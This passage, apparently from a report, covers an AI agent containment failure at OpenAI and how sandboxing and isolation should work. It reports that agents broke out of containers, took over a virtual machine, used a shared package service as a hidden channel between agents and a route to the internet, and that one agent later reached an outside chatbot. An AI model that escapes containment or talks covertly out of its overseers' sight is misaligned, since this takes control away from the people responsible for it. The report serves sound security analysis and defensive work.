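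METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. METR therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed or of the 100-fold improvement.

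The investigators could not run the main research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

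It needed that access because people could not read so much text in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The same model had powered some of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

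### Whether a sandbox can hold a capable agent

One view is that OpenAI built and ran this sandbox badly. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises the company for doing nothing when a team saw the messages in May, and for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. The agents used a known flaw of this kind to take over the machine on 19 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

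These mistakes explain why the incident lasted so long and went so far, but they only partly explain the escape. The agents also used flaws that nobody had known about, which faster patching would not have removed. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. After it closed the known routes in July, the agents found another in about a day.

Others conclude that ordinary sandboxes are no longer good enough. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) argues that a virtual machine won't contain an agent, and cites an August test by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm gave a hacking-oriented version of GPT-5.6 the chance to escape from a standard virtual machine, and the model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that such machines cannot contain it. A virtual machine includes a lot of software that an attacker can probe, and even a seemingly harmless feature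 such as a display adds more.

The OpenAI incident supports part of this argument. Two agents independently broke out of their containers on 9 July and took control of the virtual machine around them. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but the next layer of protection stopped it until it used the package service. The first message board did not involve a breakout. Stronger isolation around each agent would have left the shared service in place, and with it the channel between the agents.

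A third view is that the known principles are sound but OpenAI did not apply them fully. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted process. By that standard, the agents should not have had the same credentials or write access to a common service, and that service should have been able to contact only the package registries it needed. OpenAI says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

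The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes a related distinction between a sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and limits on the agent's authority, which determine what it may do there. CoSAI's example is a gym's agent that was restricted to a particular booking service but not to a particular customer's reservations. OpenAI's agents likewise had a good reason to reach the package service, but not to leave messages in it or send requests to other websites.

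This third explanation fits the evidence best, although it is easier to apply in hindsight, because a package service looks harmless. Following the principles can also make agents less useful. OpenAI first responded by removing the service from this environment entirely, which made it harder for agents to install the software they needed.

OpenAI's longer-term changes draw on all three views. It has set clearer rules for who can stop a test, and it now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. Two separate layers of network controls surround these machines, so that a failure in one should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the machines can still reach. It uses its own models to attack the sandboxes and find weaknesses first, though this testing cannot prove that no flaws are left.

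OpenAI's sandbox did not yet have these protections, so the incident cannot show whether a sandbox with them would have contained the agents. The agents have also kept finding ways out. In late September, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent that had reached a chatbot outside the company.
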